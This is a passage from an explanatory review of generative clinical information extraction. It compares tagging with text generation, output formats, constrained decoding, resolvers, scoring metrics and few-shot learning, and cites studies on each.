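# Clinical information extraction as text generation: learning from few labels, reasoning traces and whether they can be trusted

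## What does it mean to extract clinical information by generating text?

Clinical information extraction converts free text in medical records into structured data, such as a table of symptoms, drugs, doses and dates that a computer can search and count. If a doctor writes "Chest pain began two days ago. No fever. Started aspirin 81 mg daily," the system should record that the patient has had chest pain for two days, has no fever, and takes 81 mg of aspirin a day. Until recently, the best systems did this by labeling every word of the note. Since 2022, many researchers have instead asked a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, to write out the extracted information.

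### What the notes hold and who needs it

Medical records also have coded fields, where the clinician picks a diagnosis or a drug from a fixed list. According to the systematic review *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, clinicians don't put everything there partly because the available codes can be too coarse for what they found, and because finding the right one takes time and attention. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, a British study, gives "Neuropathic pain" as an example of a symptom code and "shooting pain in upper right leg during the night, disturbing her sleep" as an example of free text.

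It is hard to measure how much clinical information is recorded only in text. The common estimate that 80% of health record data is unstructured comes from business data, according to Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*. They compared codes and notes in the records of 1.8 million Dutch general-practice patients. Only 13% of the clinical concepts their software found in the notes had a similar coded entry in the same patient's record, while 42% of the coded entries had a match in the notes. The software worked from a dictionary, so the unmatched 87% probably includes some trivia and some errors, but the gap is still large. It also varies by illness, with almost twelve text concepts per coded event in visits for depression and just over one in visits for diabetes. Coded hospital records can be incomplete too.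 *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* cites a London audit from the COVID-19 pandemic in which only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses appeared on the coded problem lists.

Epidemiologists need these facts for research, hospitals for quality improvement, and decision-support software as input. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* that many projects still depend on manual chart review, in which a person reads each record and fills in a form. The chart review used in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covered 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary.

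### Why labelled notes are scarce

The established way to teach a computer this job is to use notes in which experts have labelled every symptom, drug or date. Privacy law is one obstacle to getting them. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* explains that under the "Safe Harbor" method of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of information from a dataset before it counts as de-identified. HHS, the US health department, applies this rule to free text too, where identifiers are hard to spot because "5/97", for example, might be a date or a ratio. It also says that a narrative of someone's history or lifestyle can identify the patient by its context alone. Some hospitals therefore release no notes. The Boston notes used in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* stay private because de-identifying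 them would alter the language being studied.

Researchers who want a common set of clinical notes often use MIMIC, a de-identified database of hospital records. Access requires a course in human-subjects research and a signed data use agreement, which bars users from passing the data to third parties. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, explains in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) that this includes sending notes to an outside company's model over the internet. It strongly recommends running models locally. This is probably one reason so many clinical studies test open models that a laboratory can run on its own machines.

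Someone qualified then has to do the labelling. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, researchers recruited fifteen clinicians to label 300 samples from MIMIC. Ten quit because of the access training and the difficulty of the work, and the labelling took about 15 months. The team had planned the 300 samples as a pilot but used them as the final set. Judging the tone of a whole note is harder than marking drug names, so this case is near the difficult end of the range. Labels also tend to be useful for only one question. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, a systematic review, describes one team that marked 8,288 radiology reports as "fall" or "not fall" and another that marked 3,467 psychotherapy notes for the use of evidence-based therapy, and neither set of labels would help anyone find drug doses.

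Even two sets of labels for the same question may not fit together, because hospitals write different guidelines for their annotators. *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction* (Wagholikar, Torii and colleagues, 2013) compared notes marked for medical problems at the Mayo Clinic with notes from i2b2, a US programme that ran shared competitions on clinical text. The i2b2 annotators included articles and pronouns, as in "the cough" and "his cancer". The Mayo annotators left those words out, but did mark "cancer" in "cancer department". Systems were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of outputs that are right with the share of true items found. Counting only exact matches, a system trained and tested on Mayo notes scored 0.58, and one trained and tested on i2b2 notes scored 0.79. When systems were trained on one set and tested on the other, they scored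 0.38 and 0.40. Adding the i2b2 notes to the Mayo training data lowered the Mayo system's F1 by 0.12, and automatically deleting the articles and possessive pronouns reduced that loss to 0.06. Wagholikar and colleagues estimate that labelling a local set from scratch takes several hundred hours.

Shared guidelines don't fully solve this, because clinicians at different hospitals also write differently. *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing* (Livieratos, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes poor transfer between hospitals as a persistent problem for the models that came before large language models.

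### One note, tagged and then generated

Finding the phrases in a text that name things of given types is named entity recognition (NER). The older way to do it is sequence labelling, in which a model gives every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) a tag. B marks the beginning of an entity, I marks its continuation, and O marks a token outside any entity. For the example note, with five entity types, the right tags are these:

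| Text | Tags |
|---|---|
| Chest pain began two days ago . | B-Symptom, I-Symptom, O, B-Onset, I-Onset, I-Onset, O |
| No fever . | O, B-Symptom, O |
| Started aspirin 81 mg daily . | O, B-Drug, B-Dose, I-Dose, B-Frequency, O |

The model that assigns the tags is usually an encoder model, a type of network that reads text and classifies its tokens but does not write. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best known. For each token $x_i$ in the note $X$, the encoder computes a list of numbers $h_i$ that represents the token in its context. A final layer holds one list of weights $w_k$ for every possible tag $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

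$$p(t_i = k \mid X) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h_i)}$$

Each of the five types has a B tag and an I tag, which with the O tag makes 11 tags. Each tag has its own list of weights, and training on labelled notes sets these weights.

The tags don't show that the patient has no fever, since fever has the same tag as chest pain, and they don't link 81 mg to aspirin. To capture both facts, a tagging system needs further labels and usually a second model for relation extraction.

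In generative extraction a language model writes the entities out. Its output for the same note might be:

- Symptom: chest pain; onset: two days ago; status: present
- Symptom: fever; status: absent
- Drug: aspirin; dose: 81 mg; frequency: daily

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*, a survey, write the generative task as

$$p(Y \mid X, P) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

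where $X$ is the note, $P$ is the prompt (the text that instructs the model), and $Y$ is an answer of $m$ tokens. The model picks each token $y_i$ in the light of the note, the prompt and $y_{<i}$, everything it has written so far.

### What changes

In the tagging formula, the entity types are part of the network, so adding "allergy" means adding weights to the last layer and labelling notes to train them. In the generative formula, the types appear only in the prompt $P$, so adding "allergy" means adding a word to the prompt. The prompt then also has to define what each type covers, as the annotators' guideline does in tagging. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a patient who takes coumadin and has an aspirin allergy. Given a prompt for a list of medications, the model outputs coumadin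 and aspirin. That is right if "medications" means drugs that the note mentions, but dangerously wrong if it means drugs that the patient takes.

A tagger also returns only spans, which are continuous stretches of the note. It may choose the wrong span, but the words always appear in the note. A generative model may write "acetylsalicylic acid" for "aspirin", "48 hours ago" for "two days ago", or the name of a drug that the note never mentions. In *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine*, Tian, Jin and colleagues (2023) list both rephrasing and inventing plausible content among the problems of the approach. Generative extraction therefore needs a resolver, code that maps the model's text to structured labels.

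Tasks sometimes need this freedom. Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, on abstracts of clinical trials. GPT-3 was worse than an encoder model trained on 4,800 labelled examples at marking the words that name a treatment (F1 of 0.61 against 0.69). But it was better at listing the distinct treatment groups in each trial, which is what readers of trials want to know. It was right for 85% of abstracts, against 35% for the encoder. The second test had only 20 abstracts, but the gap is wide because marked words still have to be sorted into groups, while GPT-3 wrote the groups directly.

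The last change is that a model that generates text can also generate reasons for its answer. For the example note, it might add, "The word 'No' comes before 'fever', so fever is absent." Because each token depends on the earlier tokens $y_{<i}$, these reasons can alter the answer only if the model writes them before it.

Generative models are slower than encoders because they produce their answer token by token, while an encoder tags all the tokens of a passage at once. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) found that BERT-type models processed notes 5 to 28 times faster than Meta's generative LLaMA models.

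### Prompts, training and reasons

A generative model can work without any labelled notes. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the instruction and the note. In few-shot use, it also contains a few worked examples, such as two other notes with their correct lists. Neither method changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on labelled examples, often hundreds or thousands.

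Models that extract information by generating text can also be trained on many labels. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on more than 1,400 labelled notes to copy out each sentence with markup around the entities, a format midway between tagging and a free list. On notes from the main source of the training data, their largest LLaMA-3 model barely beat BERT (F1 of 0.932 against 0.921). On notes from institutions that neither model had seen in training, its lead was larger (0.872 against 0.798). The model didn't write out any reasons, so written reasoning can't explain the larger lead.

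A rationale is the reasons a model writes for its answer, whether before or after the answer. A reasoning trace is step-by-step text written before the answer, and chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to write one. Reasoning models, which are newer, write long traces by default because their training rewarded it.

A rationale is grounded if a reader can find its claims in the source note, plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose the model writes that aspirin is a current drug "because the patient started it for chest pain". Many doctors would find this plausible, but the rationale is not fully grounded if the note never gives a reason for the aspirin. The note cannot show whether the rationale is faithful, because that depends on how the model reached its answer.

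### A short history

Early systems such as MetaMap and MedLEE matched notes against dictionaries and hand-written rules. People could inspect the rules, but the systems coped badly with new writing styles and new hospitals. Next came statistical taggers, which learn from labelled notes. Extraction dominated the field, and Hu and colleagues count it as the subject of 8 of the 10 i2b2 and n2c2 competitions between 2006 and 2019. BERT arrived in 2018, and *Domain-specific versus general large language models* reports that BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, versions with extra training on biomedical and clinical text, consistently beat the statistical taggers. Around 2021 and 2022, before prompting was used for extraction, researchers built systems such as TANL and UIE by fine-tuning models of modest size (T5 and BART) on labelled examples to write entities and relations as text. In 2022 Agrawal and colleagues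 showed that GPT-3 could extract information from clinical notes when given a prompt with one example or none. ChatGPT followed at the end of that year, and by the end of May 2023 Tian and colleagues counted 582 articles on it or on large language models in PubMed, the medical literature database. Much of the clinical evidence concerns GPT-3 and the first LLaMA generations, which are now old models. Tagging is still used. *I-NOWJ*, a recent paper on finding substance-use terms in clinical text, keeps it on the ground that large language models are less reliable about exact spans.

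### Three claims to test

Luo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for switching from tagging to generation in *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning*, a study of how notes describe a patient's main complaint. They expect generation to need fewer labels, to give better answers by having the model reason in steps as a physician would, and to be easier for people to interpret.

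Prompting can remove the need for labelled training data, but researchers still need labels to test the system. Agrawal and colleagues wrote their prompts with five examples per task, yet two annotators had to label 105 snippets for each new clinical task to find out whether the prompts worked. In November 2026, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) still relied for its testing on 380 notes that two people had labelled by hand for 29 conditions.

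The claim about accuracy combines writing the answer as text with writing reasons first. Hu and colleagues got their gains from writing the answer as text, without the reasons. To show that reasoning improves accuracy, an experiment has to run the same model on the same notes with and without it. A result from a 2023 model may also not hold for a 2026 reasoning model.

Luo and colleagues call the tagging models black boxes and claim that written reasons make a model interpretable. This could mean that a clinician can check an answer faster with the reasons beside it, which requires the reasons to be grounded. It could also mean that the reasons reveal how the model works, which requires them to be faithful. Luo and colleagues rely on this second, stronger meaning when they suggest that people could guide the model's output by analysing its reasoning, since that works only if the reasoning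 produces the answer.

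## How is generated text turned into structured data and scored?

A language model produces text, but a database needs structured data, such as a row for aspirin with "81 mg" in the dose column. To convert the text, developers request a format in the prompt, sometimes prevent the model from producing any other format, run the output through a resolver, and often search the note for each extracted phrase. Any of these steps can introduce errors. So can scoring, where changing the matching rule can change which system ranks first.

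### Requesting a format

For the sentence "Started aspirin 81 mg daily", three common formats look like this:

```
List:     - aspirin; dose: 81 mg; frequency: daily
Markers:  Started <drug>aspirin</drug> <dose>81 mg</dose> daily.
JSON:     {"drug": "aspirin", "dose": "81 mg", "frequency": "daily"}
```

A list is easy for people to read, but its punctuation can be ambiguous to a program. JSON, a standard text format made of named fields, loads directly into a program. The model can also copy out the whole sentence with markers around each entity, which uses extra tokens but shows exactly where each entity is.

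Another option is to ask the model for positions directly, such as characters 50 to 56 for "aspirin" in the example note, but models are bad at this kind of counting. According to *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), they usually named the right entity but gave slightly wrong positions, and their scores rose a lot when the scoring ignored positions.

The evidence on the other formats is mixed. *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model, on three formats. Light marker symbols beat both JSON and HTML tags, but JSON probably did poorly because that version required numeric positions. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) reports that JSON did better than inline tags with prompting alone. On a set of disease mentions, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.6 with JSON and 71.3 with tags,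 while the stronger GPT-4o scored 82.7 and 80.1. The choice of format therefore seems to matter less as models improve.

The output format requested in the prompt made a large difference for models from 2023. Del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores (2025), in *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral models on 90 clinical cases. The programming model Code Llama gave at least one usable entity for 99% of the documents when the prompt requested a simple dictionary of lists, but for only 16% when it requested nested JSON.

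### Forcing the format

Constrained decoding guarantees JSON output, whereas a prompt can only request it. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields and their types. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens can validly come next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, if the schema defines a dose as a string, then after `"dose":` the model must open a quotation mark before it can write a digit.

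In the notation of the generative formula, let $V_C(y_{<i})$ be the set of tokens that the schema permits after the text so far. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the constrained probability of the next token as

$$p_C(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i}) = \frac{p(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in V_C(y_{<i})]}{Z_i}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and $Z_i$ is the total probability that the model originally gave to the permitted tokens. Multiplying over the whole answer gives, for any answer $Y$ that fits the schema,

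$$p_C(Y \mid X, P) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, P)}{\prod_i Z_i}$$

No $Z_i$ is larger than 1, so the constraint never lowers the probability of a valid answer. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that constrained decoding doesn't lower accuracy if the prompt and any reasoning trace stay the same and the schema admits the correct answer. Their experiments with open models on arithmetic and letter puzzles are consistent with the proof. The group attributes most of the harm found in earlier studies to differences in prompt and format between the constrained and unconstrained conditions.

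The formula also shows that the method raises the probability of every valid answer, right or wrong, since "fever: present" is as valid as "fever: absent".

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 general tasks. With constrained decoding, every output fitted the schema, compared with 79% to 100% without it, depending on the model. The constraints also corrected some values, such as prices that a model had written as text instead of numbers. But the smallest model still made one function call where the task needed two, and another model wrote an email that fitted the schema but had "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as its body.

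The clinical evidence is similar. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on Japanese case reports with 113 entity types. The best zero-shot F1 was 0.337, while two fine-tuned BERT models scored about 0.84. Invalid JSON clearly did not explain the low zero-shot scores, because using a JSON schema changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 across seven zero-shot models.

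In the same study, the constraint reduced one model's F1 from 0.150 to zero. That model, LLM-jp-4-32B, writes a reasoning trace before it answers, but the schema applied to the whole output and so prevented it from writing the trace. When Han and colleagues let it reason freely and constrained only the final answer, its F1 was 0.172, although it also had 900 more tokens to work with.

Very large schemas also cause problems. *ExtractBench* (2026) covers long documents with schemas of up to 369 fields. Turning on commercial providers' structured-output modes cut the number of valid outputs from 107 to 77 out of 210, partly because each provider supports only some features of the schema language and rejects the rest.

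A token limit can also cut off a model's output before it is complete. Han and colleagues first capped their fine-tuned models at 900 tokens per sentence. About a fifth of the 433 test sentences hit the cap, and those sentences held about half of all the entities. With this cap, the eight larger models scored 0.82 to 0.83, slightly below BERT. With caps of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same models scored 0.88 to 0.91, above BERT.

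Developers can also check the output afterwards. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026), a program checks each field for type, range and permitted codes, and sends any errors back to the model, which gets up to three attempts. Anything that still fails would go to a person. These checks can catch errors that a grammar misses, such as impossible values, but like a grammar they accept values that are plausible but wrong.

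### The resolver

Agrawal and colleagues define the resolver as a function $R$. Let $x$ be the note, $a$ any side information (such as which abbreviation to expand), $p(x,a)$ the prompt that results from filling a template with both, and $f$ the language model. The structured answer is then

$$R(x, a, f(p(x,a)))$$

In their example, $x$ is "switched Advil for Tylenol", there is no side information, and the prompt ends with "List medications". The model returns the string "Tylenol and Advil", which the resolver turns into a list containing "Tylenol" and "Advil". The list doesn't show that the patient has stopped taking Advil, so their real task also asked whether each drug was active, discontinued or neither.

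The resolver takes both the note and the model's text as input, so it can compare them. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-3 only an instruction, it sometimes listed one drug per line and sometimes separated drugs with commas. It put the status after a colon, in parentheses, or in a heading over a group of drugs. The resolver needed 32 lines of code to convert these answers to one format, remove doses and routes, delete any word that wasn't in the note, and discard strings that contained only filler words.

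When the prompt included one formatted example, GPT-3 followed its format. The resolver then only had to split the text at the bullets and read the status from the parentheses, which shortened its code to 8 lines. On a separate task, finding what a pronoun refers to, the resolver shrank from 50 lines to 1. An example with a wrong answer worked about as well on that task as a correct one, which suggests that GPT-3 mostly learned the format from the example.

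Newer models that write JSON have removed much of the parsing, but researchers still have to decide how to handle irregular output. Han and colleagues had to choose which JSON array to read when a model wrote more than one. When an array stopped halfway, they kept the complete entries and closed the brackets.

### Finding each phrase in the note

Some uses need the exact span, such as highlighting the source of an entry for a reader or comparing a generative model with a tagger. This is simple if the model marked the spans with tags. *Cross-Lingual Clinical Annotation Projection as Constrained Text Generation* (2026) deletes the tags, checks that the remaining text matches the original document exactly, and counts characters to find where each span starts and ends.

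When the model outputs a list or JSON, the code has to search the note for each extracted phrase, which may occur several times. If a note has "aspirin allergy" in one section and "aspirin 81 mg" in a later section, the first match for "aspirin" is the wrong place to look for the dose. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026), from an agricultural project, has the model state which occurrence it means. The code then looks for an exact match, and if that fails, it ignores capitalization first, then spacing, then punctuation.

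Some phrases still won't match because the model changed the words. *PersianAnonymizer* (2026), a project on Persian messages, accepts any stretch of the original that is at least 60% similar to the model's phrase. Fewer than 5% of the entities needed this looser matching, and about 1% couldn't be placed at all. Most of those were stray fragments in another script.

A threshold like that seems risky for clinical notes. One common similarity measure doubles the number of characters that two strings share in order and divides by their combined length, which makes "two days" and "ten days" 75% similar. If the note contained "two days ago" and the model wrote "ten days", the search would succeed and link the wrong duration to a real place in the note.

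### What still goes wrong

For the example note, the typical failures look like this:

| Failure | Output | Can simple code catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Drug: acetylsalicylic acid | Yes, but it may delete a correct answer |
| Wrong boundaries | Dose: 81 mg daily | Only with a rule about doses |
| Invented entry | Drug: ibuprofen | Yes, the word isn't in the note |
| Negated finding listed as present | Symptom: fever | No, the word is in the note |
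| Invalid format | JSON that stops halfway | Yes |

Boundary errors are often trivial. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-3 left out the word "for" from a duration, while the annotators had included it. Other boundary errors change the entity's type. In the Japanese notes, annotators had marked a phrase for the superficial dermis, a layer of the skin, as one tissue, but a fine-tuned model split it into "dermis", a tissue, and "superficial layer", a location.

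The way a prompt asks a question can lead a model to invent entries. Agrawal and colleagues at first used one prompt for active medications and another for discontinued ones, each ending with "if any". If a note had two active drugs and no discontinued ones, GPT-3 tended to answer the second prompt with the active drugs. Checking the answers against the text of the note would not have caught this error, because the drugs did appear there. Agrawal and colleagues fixed it by using a single prompt that asked for all the medications and the status of each.

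How well models handle negation depends heavily on training. Fine-tuned models in the Japanese study scored well on the category for negated findings in the patient (F1 of 0.95 for the model that Han and colleagues examined closely), but they had been trained on 1,672 labelled sentences.

### Leaving less to the model

Some of these errors disappear if ordinary code does part of the job. In *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) tested this on instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks", from which a system must extract the test and its date. They compared zero-shot GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B with a pipeline in which an encoder model found the test and the time phrase, linked them, and passed the phrase to fixed rules that calculated the date. The two generative models nearly always named the right test (F1 of 0.93 to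 0.99) but often got the date wrong. LLaMA-3, for example, turned "ten mos" into 182 days. For the test and date together, the generative models scored only 0.51 to 0.57, against 0.99 or more for the pipeline.

The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one. The notes were synthetic, and the answer key counted a month as 30 days, just as the pipeline's rules did. A model that gave the true calendar date two months ahead would usually have missed by a day or two and scored nothing. But the generative models were off by 6 to 24 days on average, so the 30-day rule doesn't explain most of their error. Laufer and colleagues point out that a current model that can run code could use a calculator for the arithmetic.

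*LLM StructCore* uses the same division of labour for a whole form. Zabolotnii (2026) built the system for a competition on filling in a 134-item form about breathlessness from clinical notes. The median note has values for only about 12 items, so a system that guesses will produce many false positives.

In the first stage, a language model condenses the note into JSON with nine keys, such as vitals, medications and symptoms. The second stage uses code instead of a language model. The code reads the summary line by line, matches each name to an official item (so "hr" becomes "heart rate"), drops positive findings that lack supporting words, and converts values to the permitted vocabulary, so "Heart Rate: 105 bpm" becomes "tachycardic". It marks any item missing from the summary as "unknown".

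Models produce valid output much more easily when they have only a few keys to fill. In preliminary tests, a 4-billion-parameter model produced invalid JSON more than 30% of the time when it had to fill all 134 fields directly. With nine keys, every output parsed without constrained decoding, although Zabolotnii's count for small models covers only ten notes. Zabolotnii also tried a language model for the second stage, but it wrote "present" where the form required "y".

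On 80 development notes, the filters for unsupported findings cut false positives for four high-risk items from 46 to 14. Without them, a mention of cancer screening or a family history of cancer could be recorded as "active neoplasia" (a current cancer).

Accuracy was still moderate. With Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, StructCore scored 0.63 on the hidden English test notes, while the winning team scored 0.68. Zabolotnii attributes more than 85% of the errors to facts that the first stage left out. This is hard to reconcile with the development results, where the system made more false positives (170) than it missed items (128). The second stage or the wording of the summaries must have caused many of the other errors.

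### How much the set-up changes the answer

Builders of such systems must choose a prompt, a model and a schema, usually without seeing what the alternatives would have produced. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) compared two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano) and three prompts with identical fields on hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC. The first prompt was in plain prose, the second asked for quotations from the note before the answers, and the third was a questionnaire. Each model filled in 17 flags, such as acute kidney injury or cognitive impairment, with "yes", "no" or "not documented", and picked the main reason for admission from 47 tags.

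Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of notes on which two runs agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On 1,500 notes, the median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one.

When two prompts gave different answers, 69% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. So the models were fairly consistent about whether a patient had a condition, but much less consistent about whether the note ruled it out or never mentioned it. Many real notes are vaguer than "no fever", which makes this harder to judge. A team that needs the distinction would do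 well to test it separately.

The tag for the main reason for admission depended more on the model than on the prompt. Switching between the two models with the same prompt changed the tag on 46% to 48% of notes, while giving the large model a new prompt changed it on roughly one note in eight. The small model was more sensitive to the prompt, and a new one changed its tag on 26% to 32% of notes in a larger sample. If a hospital upgraded its model halfway through a study, its admission statistics could shift even if its patients had not changed.

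Murin had no human labels, so these figures measure stability rather than accuracy, and two prompts can agree on a wrong answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports accuracy for one similar choice. Trimming the schema in the prompt to a short list of candidate fields raised the F1 of Llama 4 from 61.3 to 68.9 (out of 100) but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 77.3 to 76.1, so a setting that helps one model may not help another.

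### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring starts with an answer key, the list of items that human annotators marked. Let TP (true positives) be the number of output items that match an item in the key. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{\text{items in the output}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{\text{items in the key}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

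Suppose the guideline for the example note covers the symptoms the patient has, when they began, and the drugs and their doses. The key then has four items: chest pain, two days ago, aspirin, and 81 mg. Suppose a model returns five: chest pain, two days ago, aspirin, 81 mg daily, and fever.

| Matching rule | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.67 |
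| Overlapping text | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.89 |

The output is the same in both rows, and the only difference is whether "81 mg daily" counts as a match for "81 mg".

Exact matching penalizes a harmless extra word in the dose more than an invented fever. The dose counts as two errors, because "81 mg daily" is a false positive and the missing "81 mg" is a false negative. The fever counts only as a false positive. F1 would be 0.75 if the dose were the only mistake and 0.89 if the fever were.

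Overlap matching fixes that but can count wrong answers as correct. Han and colleagues count a match if the labels agree and either text contains the other, so "1 mg" can match "81 mg". Their best model scored 0.914 with overlap matching and 0.880 with exact matching.

An average score can also hide poor results on some types of entity. Han and colleagues pool all entities into one score, so common types dominate it. One of their models scored 0.91 overall but only 0.28 on numerical values that didn't belong to the patient's own results. The competition StructCore entered instead averages F1 over the items of the form, so a rare item counts as much as a common one.

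The answer key can be wrong too. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), which covers social determinants of health such as housing and employment, a manual review attributed 55 apparent errors to the model and 23 to the answer key or the scoring. In one case, the model marked a different word than the annotators did to indicate the patient's living situation. When F1 scores are high, a small difference between models may therefore reflect the annotators' habits more than the models' quality.

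### Scoring by meaning

Neither text rule gives any credit to "48 hours ago" as a match for "two days ago". The smallest change is to normalise both texts before comparing them. Chavan removed capitals, spaces and punctuation, which eliminated ten false alarms such as "TechCorp Inc." against "TechCorp Inc". That was sensible for business cards, but in a prescription it would make "2.5 mg" identical to "25 mg".

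BERTScore, which dates from 2019, compares the vectors that an encoder model computes for each token. Let $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be the vectors of the tokens in the key and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ those of the tokens in the output, all scaled to length 1, so that the product of two vectors measures how similar they are. Each token is paired with its closest counterpart on the other side:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \, r_i \cdot c_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \, r_i \cdot c_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

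Encoders learn from context, and number words occur in much the same contexts, so an encoder can rate different numbers as similar. If the key has "two days" and the output has "ten days", and the similarity is 0.95 for the two occurrences of "days" and 0.80 for "two" and "ten", then $P$, $R$ and $F$ are all about 0.88, which would pass many thresholds. A correct paraphrase such as "48 hours" could easily score lower, because neither of its words appears in the key.

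The other option is a judge, a second language model that decides whether the output means the same as the answer key. Luo and colleagues used one in their OPQRST study and compared it with a physician. A good judge can recognize that "48 hours" means "two days", but its decision depends on its instructions and on which details it takes into account. A judge instructed to check whether both texts describe recent chest pain may accept "chest pain for ten days" as a match for "chest pain for two days".

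Model judges seem to be weakest at noticing what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares them with clinicians on whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. When a judge passed an answer that the clinician had found incomplete, its explanation showed no sign of the clinician's concern in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the scoring method. Chatbot answers are longer and looser than extracted fields, but a missed drug is the same type of error, and counting matches against an answer key would catch it.

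Clinicians who check extractions by hand can make a finer distinction. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of fields from discharge summaries, they used a separate label for items worded much like the source but different in a way that would affect a clinical reader. The scoring counts these as false positives, along with fabrications. "Ten days" for "two days" would fall under this label, and overlap rules and vector similarity are most likely to accept this kind of error as a match.

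### When the metric picks the wrong winner

Results can depend heavily on the unit of scoring. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on trial abstracts, GPT-3 trailed the supervised encoder at marking treatment words but was far ahead at listing each trial's groups, or arms.

Part of GPT-3's low token score came from the resolver and the annotation rules. GPT-3 wrote a list of trial arms, and the resolver turned it into token labels by marking every word of the abstract that also appeared in the list. In one trial the correct arms were inhaled fluticasone and placebo, and GPT-3 named both. But the annotators had left out "inhaled" and had marked "placebo-controlled", which the resolver did not mark, so this fully correct answer got an F1 of 0.70. The annotators had agreed only moderately on the token labels, with a kappa of 0.59.

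If anything, the comparison of arms favored the encoder, because Agrawal and colleagues assumed that a later step would split and merge the encoder's marked phrases perfectly wherever the necessary information was there. The encoder still failed on 13 of the 20 abstracts, most often because it missed an arm altogether.

With so few abstracts, the exact success rates are uncertain, but it is much more certain that GPT-3 is better than the encoder on this task. GPT-3 failed on three abstracts, and the encoder failed on the same three and ten more, so GPT-3 was right every time the two systems differed. If they were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 500 tries.

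## What can be learned from a few labelled notes?

The encoder that did worse than GPT-3 at listing trial arms was trained on 4,800 labelled abstracts, and few clinical teams have that many. A team with ten labelled notes can put some of them in a prompt as worked examples or use them to fine-tune a model. Which works better depends mostly on how many labels the team has and how much the annotators' definitions differ from ordinary usage.

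### Two ways to use a label

In few-shot prompting, the examples become part of the prompt. With $k$ labelled examples, the prompt in the generative formula is

$$P = (\text{instruction}, X_1, Y_1, \dots, X_k, Y_k)$$

where each $X_j$ is an example note and $Y_j$ is its correct list of entities. The model's weights stay the same. The examples affect only the answer to this prompt, so the developer has to send them again with every note and pay for the extra tokens each time.

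Fine-tuning changes the weights. For an encoder, training looks for weights that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(t_i = k_i \mid X)$$

Here $k_i$ is the tag that the annotators gave to token $i$. The loss is small when the model gives these tags a high probability, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The weights for the tags usually start out random, so the model has to learn from the labelled notes that the "Drug" tag refers to drugs.

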